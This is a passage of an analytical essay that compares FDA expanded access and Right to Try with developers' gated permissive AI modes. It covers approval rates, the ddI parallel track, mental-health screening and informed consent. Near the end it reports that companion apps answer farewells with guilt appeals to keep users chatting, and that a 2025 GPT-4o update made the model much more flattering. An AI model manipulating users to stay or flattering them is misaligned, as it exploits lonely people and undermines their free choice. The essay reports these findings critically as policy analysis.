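The team also tested the drug in monkeys, which had only a temporary rise in liver enzymes. The team started KJ on a low dose, tripled it for the second infusion and raised it by another 50% for the third. He had no serious side effects. He could eat more protein, needed less medication, and got through childhood infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia. He will need monitoring for life and probably some continued treatment, and one child's progress over a few months can't show how long the benefit will last. Still, KJ got a treatment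 made for him in less than seven months, for a disease too rare for any company's ordinary drug programme.

The FDA's statistics record a case like this as an ordinary approval. But the doctors had met the agency before applying and broadly agreed with it on the animal studies, the checks for stray edits, the manufacturing and the treatment plan, so the FDA presumably had little reason left to refuse. Some of the 99% may therefore be requests for which early advice made a refusal unnecessary, and neither the approval rate nor the 11% would fully capture that advice.

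The doctors don't want to start from scratch for each child. Under their plan, a new mutation would need only an addition to an existing application, with laboratory data on the one component that changes. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the FDA published guidance with a related aim in October 2026, setting out a framework for approving therapies that benefit different subsets of patients with the same disease.

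### Taking the regulator away

To use Right to Try, a patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. Bodie (2021), in *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, a report for Congress, sets out how the two routes differ:

| | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give permission | The company, the FDA and an ethics board | The company |
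| When the drug is available | During or after any trial phase | After phase 1, while development continues |
| Consent | To federal standards | In writing, but the law does not define it |
| Serious, unexpected reactions | The sponsor must report them quickly | The company reports serious adverse events once a year |
| Protection from lawsuits | None specific to the route | For companies, and for doctors unless they are grossly negligent, reckless or worse |

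The law also limits how the FDA can use patients' outcomes against a drug. This limit and the protection from lawsuits were meant to remove two of the companies' main worries, but the protection may leave an injured patient with little legal recourse. Bodie contrasts this with earlier laws on childhood and smallpox vaccines, in which Congress shielded manufacturers but had the government compensate people who were harmed.

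Use of the new route did not grow quickly, as it should have if the FDA had been the main obstacle. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from the law's start in May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, for a total of 21. Each drug could have gone to one patient or to many. Companies have to tell the FDA how many patients they treated, but the agency doesn't have to publish the number and has not done so. President Trump has said repeatedly that the law saved thousands of lives, but the White House supplied no evidence when FactCheck.org asked for it. The Goldwater Institute, the free-market group that led the campaign for the law, said that it could not track use because of privacy rules.

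In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to get a drug through expanded access and 14% through Right to Try. These figures are for attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and come from only one specialty, although cancer doctors are among the most likely to need either route.

Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a group on access to unapproved drugs at New York University, points out that a large company has little reason to avoid the agency that will decide whether it can sell its drug. Doctors may also be reluctant to bypass it, which Barbara Bierer of Harvard Medical School and her co-authors attribute partly to the loss of regulatory and ethical oversight.

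Right to Try is a flawed experiment, partly because the FDA was making its own competing route easier in the same period. The agency cut the estimated time for a doctor's form from eight hours to 45 minutes, let a single member of an ethics board approve a request, and in 2019 opened an office to help cancer doctors apply. Nobody outside the FDA and the companies knows how many people took drugs under Right to Try or what happened to them, so outsiders can't tell whether skipping the review hurt anyone. But the law's record is fairly good evidence that removing the need for FDA permission did not release a large supply of drugs.

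### The case for Right to Try

For the Goldwater Institute, the main point was never the approval rate. It holds that people have a fundamental right to try to save their own lives without first applying to the government. On this view, a permission that officials almost always grant is still one that a dying adult should not have to seek. Evidence about dosing changes doesn't refute that, though it does show what a patient gives up by going without the review. (American courts have declined to recognise a constitutional right of this kind.)

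In *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (2026), Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute, says he supported the 2018 law but now thinks it failed. He concedes that its critics were right about the other barriers, including companies' reluctance to supply drugs, but he traces part of that reluctance to the FDA. He argues that because the agency still decides whether a drug can be sold, companies avoid anything that might jeopardise approval, even when the law lets them supply the drug without the agency's permission. He also objects that access depends on how much risk regulators will tolerate, when it should depend on how much patients will accept. He adds that delay is often the worst outcome for someone who is terminally ill.

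This is a better argument than the claim that the FDA turns patients away, because it fits the evidence. It would explain why companies hold back under both routes. But it is hard to test, because there are very few recorded cases of expanded access harming a drug programme, and companies also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to the FDA.

Singer would replace the FDA's veto with independent certification. Several organisations, public or private, would assess unapproved treatments and publish competing judgments, and patients would decide with their doctors. Singer's article does not address how the certifiers would get their information. Companies give the FDA their confidential results because they can't legally test or sell a drug otherwise. A certifier without that power might see only what companies chose to show it, which would make its review much less useful than the FDA's.

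He did tell FactCheck.org that the law had helped indirectly, by making more people aware of expanded access and forcing the FDA to simplify its application. Bateman-House, a critic of the law, agrees that it raised awareness. The timing partly supports them, since the FDA proposed its shorter form in February 2015, when states were already passing their own Right to Try laws.

### The companies say no more often

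"Companies are more likely to say no than the FDA, by far," Lurie told FactCheck.org. He is very probably right, but nobody has the numbers to prove it. Companies don't have to disclose how many requests they receive or refuse, and the FDA's figures leave out patients whom companies turn down. The 99% approval rate therefore covers only people who had already found a willing doctor and a willing company. *Expanded Access INDs*, a trade-press report from Pink Sheet, describes critics who see the near-perfect rate as a sign that barriers keep vast numbers of patients from applying.

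The best available figures cover drug manufacturers' stated policies. In 2019, government auditors surveyed 29 manufacturers. Nineteen said on their websites that they would consider individual requests, four said they would not, and six were still writing their pages. A company that considers requests may still refuse most of them.

Some refusals are easy to defend. Before a drug has been shown to work, a company may have made only enough for its trials, and it can't predict how many more people will ask once it has approved one request. Handling requests also takes staff time away from the trials. In March 2014 the manufacturer of an experimental antiviral drug declined to supply it to a seven-year-old boy with cancer and an infection that no approved medicine could control. Its chief executive argued that access had to be fair to everyone, and that the company must not slow an approval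 that would help hundreds or thousands of others. The company gave the boy the drug after a public campaign, so the reversal favoured a family that had managed to attract attention.

Right to Try did little about scarce supplies or busy staff, and it leaves every company free to refuse. Singer cites a 2019 report that one of the patients the Act is named after, a man with the nerve disease ALS, still couldn't get treatment because companies wouldn't provide it.

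### When the developer is also the reviewer

No published figure for gated AI modes is equivalent to the 17,806 of 17,964 medical expanded access requests that were approved. If a developer reported approving 99% of applicants, the experience with expanded access suggests that this rate alone would show little about whether its review mattered. Readers would also need to know who never applied, what conditions the reviewers added, and what information the reviewers had.

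Who reviews the requests would also matter. Drug companies are cautious about agreeing to requests, partly because supplying one patient earns them little and could complicate a much more valuable approval. The FDA's 99% approval rate therefore covers only requests that have already passed a strict filter. An AI developer that approves applicants to its own product is both sponsor and reviewer. It may fear a scandal, as some of OpenAI's investors did over the erotic mode, but each approved user can also bring in revenue, and in most cases no regulator decides whether the product can stay on sale. The developer may be much less cautious than a drug company as a result.

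KJ's doctors were in a similar position, since the people asking to use the drug had also made it. They were highly expert and had every reason to want the child to live, but they still had to satisfy an agency with no stake in the drug.

An outside reviewer of AI modes would add little but delay unless it knew something the developer did not. On most subjects the developer knows more, because it built the model, can often read the conversations, and sees what thousands of other users do in the same mode. An official who had only the application form would probably approve almost everything for lack of a reason to refuse.

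But each developer sees only its own users. If Anthropic expels a security tester for attacking a stranger's network, OpenAI may not know this when the same person applies there the following week. A reviewer that received reports from every developer would know about the expulsion. It might also notice several seemingly unrelated organisations asking different companies for help with the same dangerous task, as the FDA noticed the run of requests for one product in 2018. A government reviewer could have intelligence about who really controls an applicant, which may be part of why Anthropic involves the US government in its most permissive security tier.

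Some harm also never shows up in a developer's records. The owner of a hacked network may report the break-in to the police without knowing that the attacker used an AI model. A therapist may recognise dependence on a companion mode in a patient whose heavy use looks to the developer like satisfaction. An outside reviewer could collect such reports and match them to particular modes, but only if developers had to share their records with it, as drug companies must with the FDA.

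## Who should qualify?

The conditions for expanded access amount to a test of need. They limit an unproven drug to people with poor alternatives and protect enrolment in trials.

Limiting exposure matters because early testing says little about danger. Nichols (1991), in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*, a summary of a conference on early access, gives the example of a phase 1 trial in which none of 20 patients has a serious reaction. The true rate of serious reactions could still be as high as 17%, or one in six. At that rate, the chance that all 20 patients would escape is

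0.83²⁰ ≈ 0.024,

which is unlikely but quite possible. Someone with a good approved drug would be foolish to take that risk, but someone who will otherwise die within months might reasonably take it.

Need can make it reasonable for dying patients to take a risky drug, but the drug can still harm them. In the early 1970s, specialists came to regard a drug called IUDR as the treatment of choice for a deadly brain infection, and gave it to more than 70 patients. When researchers later ran a small controlled trial, nine of the 12 patients on IUDR showed signs of serious toxicity, and an estimated three to five died from it.

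### The parallel track

In 1989, zidovudine (AZT) was the only approved drug against HIV. Some patients could not tolerate it, and others got worse despite taking it. Larry Kramer, who founded the activist group ACT UP, said that studies took an average of seven to ten years, while people lived an average of two years after an AIDS diagnosis (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

Activists proposed a "parallel track" that would give drugs that had passed their first safety tests to people who couldn't join the trials, while the trials went ahead. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991), which is based mainly on interviews with the people involved, describes how officials came to accept the idea. Anthony Fauci, who led the main federal institute for AIDS research, had worried that early access would compete with trials. Activists convinced him that it didn't have to if only people the trials couldn't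 take were eligible. Early access might even help the trials, because some patients who had joined only to get a drug were not following the rules.

The first real test was didanosine (ddI), made by Bristol-Myers. Activists wanted it available to anyone willing to take an informed risk, while the company and the FDA wanted a narrow release. They agreed on people with "no other options" but had to negotiate what that meant. The final program admitted patients who could not tolerate AZT or were failing on it, and who could not join a trial because of its entry rules or its location.

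Some activists still thought people eligible for a trial should be free to choose the drug instead. Neil Schram, who chaired the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian physicians' group, disagreed. He argued that patients would not have enough information to choose sensibly among untested drugs.

### 290 deaths against two

By 2 March 1990, 7,545 people had enrolled in the access program and just over 700 in the trials, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' "Dear Doctor" Letter Will Warn of ddI-Associated Pancreatitis*. There had been 290 deaths in the access program and two in the trials:

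290 ÷ 7,545 ≈ 3.8%, against 2 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.3%.

The death rate was about 13 times as high in the access program. Newspapers reported the gap, and a Harvard faculty member called the program's death rates "an absolute disgrace".

But the two groups were very different. Most people in the access program had already failed on AZT or could not tolerate it, and some were too sick to travel to a trial. A program that selects people by need will mostly admit those who are likely to do badly whatever they take.

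Deaths from pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that ddI can cause, better indicate the drug's own danger. Five patients in the access program died of it, or roughly one in 1,500, compared with one patient in the trials, or roughly one in 700. A single death is far too few to show that trial patients faced the greater risk, but these figures don't suggest that ddI was 13 times as dangerous in the access program. Nichols reports that the other deaths seemed to result from AIDS itself, although complete data had not been published at the time.

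### What happened to the trials

The program did less well at protecting trial enrolment. The first access patient started on 12 October 1989, eight days before the trials began enrolling, though officials later put the gap at several weeks. Access was also much easier to arrange than a trial place. A doctor only had to contact the company, whereas one physician screened 275 patients to enrol 35 in the trials.

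By March 1990, about 400 people a week were entering the access program, compared with about 45 entering the trials. Researchers had expected the first definitive answer from a trial comparing ddI with AZT in patients who had taken AZT for more than a year, but it had enrolled only about 22% of its target of 750. By June, weekly enrolment across the three trials had fallen from 40–60 to 11, according to Pink Sheet.

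People involved disagreed about why recruitment for the ddI trials fell. Thomas Merigan, a Stanford researcher, thought the access program had probably delayed the drug's approval. Daniel Hoth, who directed the federal institute's AIDS program, replied that the trials had recruited as quickly in their first six months as any AIDS trials in history. He attributed the later fall partly to new evidence that a lower dose of AZT worked as well and was much less toxic. Stephen Carter of Bristol-Myers blamed the newspaper stories about deaths, according to Medtech Insight's *DDI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*. Fauci objected that the access program had the drug before the trials did, which he said made it "a head start" rather than a parallel track.

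Nobody planned an evaluation in advance, so we can't separate these explanations. The program probably drew away some eligible patients, as most of the trial scientists believed. The two published comparisons of ddI with AZT had 913 patients (*A Controlled Trial Comparing Continued Zidovudine with Didanosine*) and 617 (*Zidovudine Compared with Didanosine in Patients with Advanced HIV*), for a total of 1,530 instead of the 2,250 originally planned.

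The FDA approved ddI in 1991 anyway, relying on short-term blood results. By then more than 23,000 people had received it free, and safety data from the access program had helped speed the approval, according to the NIH. Proof that switching from AZT to ddI helped patients came a year later. Looking back in *Access versus Answers*, Harrington (1996), one of the activists who had pushed for the program, concluded that a much larger trial would have made the program unnecessary and given an answer within six months instead of three years. That might have worked for eligible patients, but a larger trial with the same entry rules would still have excluded the sickest. The government's draft policy for later drugs was simpler and required trials to start enrolling no later than the access program.

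Harrington also describes how thousands of people bought a similar drug, ddC, underground after Roche refused to release it on a parallel track. The FDA tested samples and found that some pills contained none of the drug while others had ten times the recommended dose.

### Who gets access in practice

A patient who meets the criteria may still not get the drug. Bristol-Myers supplied ddI free, but patients in the access program, unlike trial participants, had to pay for their doctors and laboratory tests. Lawrence Corey, a leading AIDS researcher, estimated that most people in the access program could afford private care.

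Publicity can also help patients get access. In March 2014, supporters of a boy named Josh Hardy used Facebook, Twitter and television to press Chimerix, a company with about 50 employees, to give him its experimental antiviral, brincidofovir. Within days, Chimerix and the FDA agreed on a new 20-patient study with Josh as the first patient, and he recovered from his infection. Because the study also had places for other patients, it was fairer than a private exception would have been, but it probably would not have started then without the campaign.

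Most families who campaign publicly for an experimental drug should not expect to get it. *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* (Mackey and Schoenfeld, 2016) examined 23 American campaigns, whose petitions drew between 448 and 525,738 signatures. Larger campaigns did not seem to have better chances, and many with more than 100,000 signatures reported that the patient never got the drug. The sample is too small, and the outcomes are self-reported, so the study can't provide a reliable success rate.

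A patient's hospital also affects access. Gravelin, Adamo and colleagues (2022), in *National landscape assessment of academic medical center support for expanded access*, surveyed 47 American centres, nearly all in a federally funded research network. Of the 44 that answered the question, 39 offered doctors some help with applications. Even so, the most commonly reported obstacle was that doctors didn't understand the process. Thirteen centres that could give exact figures reported 199 single-patient requests in 2018, roughly a tenth of the national total. Patients at small hospitals without research staff presumably find it harder to get access.

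In 2015, Johnson & Johnson tried to make its decisions on requests fairer by setting up an outside advisory committee with New York University's medical school. The committee, known as CompAC, includes experts in medicine and ethics as well as patient advocates. Borysowski and Górski (2020), who cite its work in *Ethics framework for treatment use of investigational drugs*, would give priority to patients who are unlikely to suffer unacceptable harm and who, on the evidence, have a better chance of benefit. Age or other personal characteristics would count only if they affected that chance, so fame and popular petitions should not count.

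A committee like this can rank only the requests it receives. Borysowski and Górski note that in at least some programs a handful of doctors submit most of the requests, so patients with less informed doctors may lose out before the ranking begins.

AI developers seldom have to ration a mode the way a company rations a small batch of a drug. But they have limited staff to check applicants, and Anthropic's Red Team applicants already wait longer than intended. If a developer reviews its largest customers first, smaller organisations with equally good reasons will wait longer. An outside committee could at least decide the order in which applicants are reviewed.

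### Four tests for a gated mode

A developer could admit people based on their age, purpose, profession or lack of known vulnerabilities. The table shows what each test can establish.

| Test | What it can establish | What it misses | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adulthood alone | The applicant is old enough to decide | Whether this adult is at unusual risk | Erotic and companion modes |
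| Stated purpose | What the applicant promises to do | Whether the promise is true | Security work, if somebody can check it |
| Professional status | An employer or professional body can vouch for the applicant | Capable amateurs, and professionals with bad intentions | Security and biology |
| No known vulnerability | The developer has found no warning sign | Problems that are hidden, undiagnosed or new | Companion modes, if anywhere |

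There is a strong case that being an adult should be enough to qualify for a mode that puts only the user at risk. Adults may drink alcohol or climb mountains without proving that they need to. But an age requirement does little to protect other people, since most of those who might attack a stranger's network are adults.

Purpose and professional status are more useful there, especially together. A stated purpose is easy to invent, but an employer can confirm it and may lose its own access if it is false. However, professional status favours people who already belong to the right institutions. An independent security researcher can be shut out, much as patients outside academic hospitals were under the early, informal drug arrangements.

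None of the four requires that the applicant's alternatives be poor, which is central to the medical test. For security work, a developer could ask testers to list legitimate tasks that the default mode refused, then check the list against its own records. This would be a fair equivalent of having tried the approved drugs, and it would keep the more permissive mode away from people who don't need it.

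Choosing users by their lack of good alternatives creates a problem for a companion mode. The people with the poorest alternatives are those with no partner and few friends, and they may also be the most likely to become dependent. A test of need would therefore prioritize the same people that a test of vulnerability would exclude.

### Are the keenest users the ones most at risk?

In insurance, adverse selection is the tendency of people who expect to make claims to buy the most coverage. A gated mode could have a similar problem if the people who most want it are also the people it harms most.

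The best-known evidence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

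The randomly assigned differences had mixed effects. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The results were more consistent for how much people chose to use it. Whichever version they had, heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end, and to socialise less.

This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT harmed people overall. An exploratory analysis found that people who form strong emotional attachments tended to end up lonelier, as adverse selection would predict, but exploratory results need to be replicated.

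*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship, and those who did so reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it intensively. The survey can't establish whether the lower wellbeing or the companionship use came first. By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The longest experiment lasted only a week, which is too short to show much about dependence.

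*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) came closer to testing a companion mode directly. Its randomised trials, with 3,532 people, varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, but extended use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health.

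Together, these studies make it fairly likely that a companion mode would attract lonelier people than the default mode does, but they don't establish that it would harm those people more than others. If a developer opened such a mode and then compared its users with everyone else, it would run into the ddI problem, because the users would probably look worse off even if the mode had done nothing to them. The developer could measure the mode's effect by randomly giving some applicants access now and others later. As with ddI, it would have to do this before opening the mode to everybody.

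### Screening for mental illness

If some people are at much greater risk, the obvious response is to exclude them. OpenAI's wellbeing council had already raised the danger of suicide. Asking applicants a few questions about recent suicidal thoughts or psychosis might prevent a death, and anyone wrongly refused would lose only a form of entertainment. On this view, a company that admits people it suspects are in danger is ignoring what it knows more than respecting their autonomy.

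But the screening would need sensitive information. A developer would ask applicants about their mental health or infer it from their conversations, and would then hold a record linking a psychiatric history to an interest in erotica. European data protection law sets stricter rules for health information. In the United States, disability law restricts rules that unnecessarily screen out disabled customers, though how far it covers online services is disputed.

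Applicants can also lie, and those who most want the mode have the strongest reason to. Some may stop confiding in the default assistant, or avoid seeing a doctor, if they fear a diagnosis will count against them. Others will go to a less careful service, much as patients bought ddC on the underground market.

Then there are the mistakes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose that a million people with the same rate applied, and that a screen caught 90% of those at risk and correctly cleared 95% of the rest. It would flag

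0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350 people correctly, and
0.05 × 998,500 ≈ 49,900 people wrongly.

The screen would wrongly turn away about 37 people for each one it correctly identified. This ratio would improve if at-risk people were more likely to apply. If 10% of applicants were at risk, the same screen would flag 90,000 people correctly and 45,000 wrongly. The case for screening therefore depends heavily on who applies, and no developer has published that data.

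Medicine does not exclude patients for being vulnerable. Borysowski and Górski think patients who have run out of treatments are especially likely to overestimate an unproven drug, but they call for more careful explanation and, where necessary, an assessment of whether the patient is able to decide. A diagnosis is a poor guide to that ability, since many people with depression can judge the risks of a chatbot well and some people with no diagnosis can't.

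On present evidence, a blanket ban on people with a psychiatric diagnosis would be hard to justify. Pausing access when someone shows signs of an immediate crisis is easier to justify, because the danger is more specific and the refusal can be temporary. Letting users exclude themselves would also help those who know they are at risk, without requiring them to explain why. But screening at application would not catch a user who is well at the time and becomes dependent three months later.

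## What does informed consent achieve?

A developer that admits any adult who asks relies mainly on that adult's consent. An act that would otherwise wrong someone can become acceptable if they consent to it, much as a patient's agreement separates surgery from assault. Ethicists usually divide valid consent into four parts. Disclosure means the person receives the facts that matter, including the alternatives. Understanding means they grasp those facts and see how they apply to their own case. Consent is voluntary if nobody forces, threatens or manipulates the person into it, and a person has capacity if they can weigh the options at the time. A signature isn't enough to make consent valid, because it is good evidence of disclosure but weak evidence of understanding, voluntariness and capacity.

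### What US law requires

Expanded access is meant to treat the patient, but the FDA also classes it as a clinical investigation, so the consent rules for research apply. The federal regulation *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 1981) requires the doctor to use language the patient can understand, allow enough time to consider, and minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence.

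The FDA published a model consent form for single patients on 22 October 2025. The form fills what *Let It Grow*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG, calls a gap in the 2017 guidance. It includes warnings about an unapproved drug and covers the length of treatment, the tests involved, who may see the patient's records, and who pays if the drug injures the patient. It sets out the alternatives, including taking no experimental drug, and suggests talking to family and friends before deciding. It also commits the doctor to telling the patient anything new about the drug's risks or benefits during treatment. Doctors don't have to use the form, and under FDA guidance they are still responsible for meeting the consent rules if they do.

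A doctor can treat an adult without consent only if the patient is in a life-threatening situation and unable to communicate, there is no time to reach a representative, and no recognised treatment is as likely to save them. A second doctor, who is not involved in the case, must normally confirm all this in writing beforehand. If there is no time for that, the second doctor reviews the decision within five working days.

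Right to Try, by contrast, leaves written consent undefined. Congress' *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) exempts the treatment from the federal consent rules, and no ethics board has to read the form, as FDA's *Right to Try* page confirms. A one-line form would apparently satisfy the federal Act, though a careful doctor can still use the FDA's model, and state law on medical consent may fill some of the gap.

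### The argument from autonomy

Suppose an unapproved drug has a 10% chance of killing a patient within weeks and a 20% chance of giving them two more years. Without it, they will die in about six months. Some people would take the drug, and others would prefer six fairly predictable months with their families. Neither choice is a mistake. A regulator may know these odds far better than the patient does, but it has no special knowledge of how much this patient values two more years.

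The argument from autonomy is strongest when experts judge the facts and the patient makes only the final decision. On this view, a competent adult facing death may accept a risk that a regulator would not accept on their behalf. The law already lets such a person refuse treatment that would save them. It also lets volunteers take an experimental drug in a trial, so it seems odd to forbid the same drug to someone who is sicker and lives too far from the hospital. The argument implies that the government should not stop a willing company from supplying the drug to a willing patient, but it doesn't imply that any company must supply it.

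### Laetrile and the dying patient

A simpler version of the argument is that dying patients have nothing to lose. The US Supreme Court considered this argument in a 1979 case about laetrile, a supposed cancer cure made from a substance in fruit seeds. Terminally ill patients had sued to stop the government from blocking its shipment and sale. An appeals court sided with them, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" meant nothing for people who would die of cancer whatever anyone did.

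The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Marshall (1979), in *United States v. Rutherford*, wrote that Congress had made no exception for the dying and had good reasons not to. A drug can be effective without curing anyone, by prolonging life or reducing pain. It is unsafe for anyone, including a dying patient, if its potential for harm is not offset by the possibility of benefit. Doctors often can't tell who is terminally ill until afterwards, so conventional treatment could have helped some of the patients who gave it up for laetrile. Marshall also listed earlier cancer "cures", including turpentine, coloured floodlamps and a paste made with Limburger cheese, to show what sellers might do if the law stopped protecting the dying.

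This is a convincing answer to the claim that the dying have nothing to lose, since they can lose months of life or an unexpected remission. It is a weaker answer to a patient who accepts the experts' estimate of the odds and still wants the drug. The Court did not need to answer that patient, because it decided only what the statute meant and left the constitutional question open. When the case returned to the appeals court, that court rejected the constitutional claim too, in *Rutherford v. United States*. On its view, patients have a protected right to decide whether to be treated at all, but the government may restrict which drugs they choose from.

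### Abigail Alliance

In 2003 the Abigail Alliance, a group of terminally ill patients and their supporters, asked the FDA to let companies sell some drugs after phase 1. It then sued, making the stronger argument that the Constitution protects a dying patient's right to take a drug that the FDA already considers safe enough for substantial human testing. A three-judge appeals panel in Washington agreed, two to one, in 2006. The full court reversed that decision, eight to two, in August 2007, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

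Writing for the majority in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*, Griffith (2007) asked whether a right to experimental drugs was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The Alliance pointed out that before 1962 federal law did not require companies to prove that drugs worked. The judges replied that governments had regulated drug safety since a Virginia law of 1736, and that a drug that had passed phase 1 was only safe enough for further testing under close supervision.

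The Alliance also compared its members to people under attack, who are allowed to take enormous risks to survive. The majority answered that self-defence covers reasonable and necessary force, but nobody had shown that these drugs would help. Because the judges found no fundamental right, they needed only a rational reason for the FDA's policy. They accepted protecting patients from drugs with unknown effects as such a reason and left the moral argument to elected politicians.

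Judge Judith Rogers dissented, joined by the chief judge. She thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. In her view, the court should have asked whether American tradition protects a person's attempt to save their own life, and she found plenty of evidence that it does. The danger of the drugs would matter at the next stage, when the government would have to show a compelling reason for its restrictions. Rogers would have sent the case back so that the FDA could try to show one, and it might have succeeded.

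The judges disagreed mainly about how broadly to describe the right, which is a question of constitutional method. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*, one lawyer agreed with the majority about the law, even though he found it abhorrent to deny dying people these drugs. So the decision shows that the government may legally override a dying patient's choice, but it doesn't settle whether the government should do so.

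Christopher Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, raises a better objection to the Alliance's plan. According to the Center for Biosimilars, he argues that the FDA's real purpose is to produce knowledge about which drugs work. Patients can't weigh a 10% risk of harm against a 20% chance of benefit unless somebody has measured both. If companies could sell drugs after phase 1, they would have less reason to pay for the trials that measure these odds, and later patients would have less evidence to base their consent on.

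### How much do patients understand?

The autonomy argument also depends on patients understanding the odds they are given, and many people in clinical trials don't. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) traces the term "therapeutic misconception" to interviews published in 1982, in which psychiatric patients failed to appreciate the difference between research and treatment. A patient with this misconception might believe that a doctor chose their dose to suit them, when a computer assigned it at random.

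Therapeutic misconception is common. *Therapeutic Misconception in Clinical Research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso, 2004) found signs of it in about 62% of 225 people interviewed across 44 trials. *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials* (Joffe, Cook and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 207 cancer patients who had joined trials. Ninety per cent were satisfied with the consent process, yet 70% did not recognise that their treatment was unproven, and 63% did not recognise that taking part might add to their risks. A developer would therefore learn very little about what users understood by asking whether they felt well informed.

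Better explanations help somewhat. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 154 people considering an imaginary trial to an ordinary consent process or to one that also explained the scientific reasons for the trial's design. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, the average was 26.4 with the extra explanation and 30.9 without it. In those groups, 52% and 56% were willing to join, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So it's possible to correct some false beliefs without scaring most people away, though considerable confusion remained.

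*Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) covers 42 trials. Videos and other multimedia significantly improved understanding in only three of 12 trials, and better-written forms did so in six of 15. Longer conversations with staff worked in three of five. Quizzing people and correcting their mistakes worked in all five trials, but Flory and Emanuel warned that some participants may only have memorised the answers.

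These figures come from research participants. But in expanded access, the doctor really is choosing the drug for the patient's benefit, so the patient isn't wrong to think of it as personal care. Bourque (2025) says in *FDA Further Expands And Clarifies Expanded Access FAQs* that this makes it even harder to convey that the drug is experimental. The more likely error is to overestimate the drug's benefit or underestimate its harm. How much this matters depends on the person. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips.

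### Does desperation make a choice involuntary?

A patient who will die without a drug can still give valid consent, even though they may feel they have no choice. Otherwise, almost nobody could consent to emergency surgery. Coercion normally requires someone to threaten to make things worse unless the victim agrees. A patient with cancer has terrible options but can still choose between them, and removing the best one would not make the patient freer.

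Desperation creates other problems, though. Borysowski and Górski warn that it can distort a patient's view of the odds, and add that a substantial share of terminally ill patients may have impaired capacity. A desperate person is also easier to exploit. The consent rules are meant to prevent pressure such as a doctor hinting that he will lose interest in a patient who declines the drug.

The same reasoning applies to a lonely adult who wants a companion mode. Loneliness doesn't make the choice involuntary, and denying them access wouldn't make them less lonely. But their loneliness gives the developer a reason to check what the person expects from the mode, and a duty not to use that loneliness to keep them there.

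### What one click can show

Developers usually obtain consent with a link to some terms and a button. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) tested how well this works by asking 543 university students to join an invented social network called NameDrop. About 74% skipped the privacy policy. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Those terms let NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of the students missed these clauses, and 93% accepted the terms.

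The experiment is stronger evidence against long documents than against online consent itself, because the students had little reason to study a social network's terms, and a gated mode could use a consent screen of five sentences. But a short warning can also fail, because people may read it, believe it and carry on as before. Some US states now require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that most users already know this and become attached anyway, and that the reminder could distress people who have nobody else to talk to. This is an opinion article, not a trial, but it identifies a real limit of disclosure, since telling users what they already know may not change their behavior.

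A bigger weakness is that users consent before they have formed any attachment. A new user of a companion mode can only guess how attachment will feel, and if dependence develops, it will be weeks or months later, when stopping is harder. The product may also make stopping harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the app replied with a guilt appeal or similar tactic in roughly 40% of cases. In the paper's experiments, such replies increased how much people chatted after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Consent that depends on the user's freedom to leave is worth less if the app discourages leaving.

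The product can also change after the user has agreed to it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more flattering. It began withdrawing the update within days and acknowledged that such behaviour could encourage emotional over-reliance. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after many complained that they had lost something like a friend. Someone who had consented to a companion in March would have had a noticeably different one in late April and might briefly have had none in August.

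Consent to a single-patient request is much more definite, because the patient agrees to a named drug at a stated dose, usually for one course of a stated length. The FDA's model form warns that treatment may end if the manufacturer stops supplying the drug, among other reasons. AI developers could easily include a similar warning.

### Ways to strengthen consent

**Comprehension questions** are cheap, and the trials of quizzes suggest that they can work. They are also easy to beat. Someone who guesses at three questions with four options each has a

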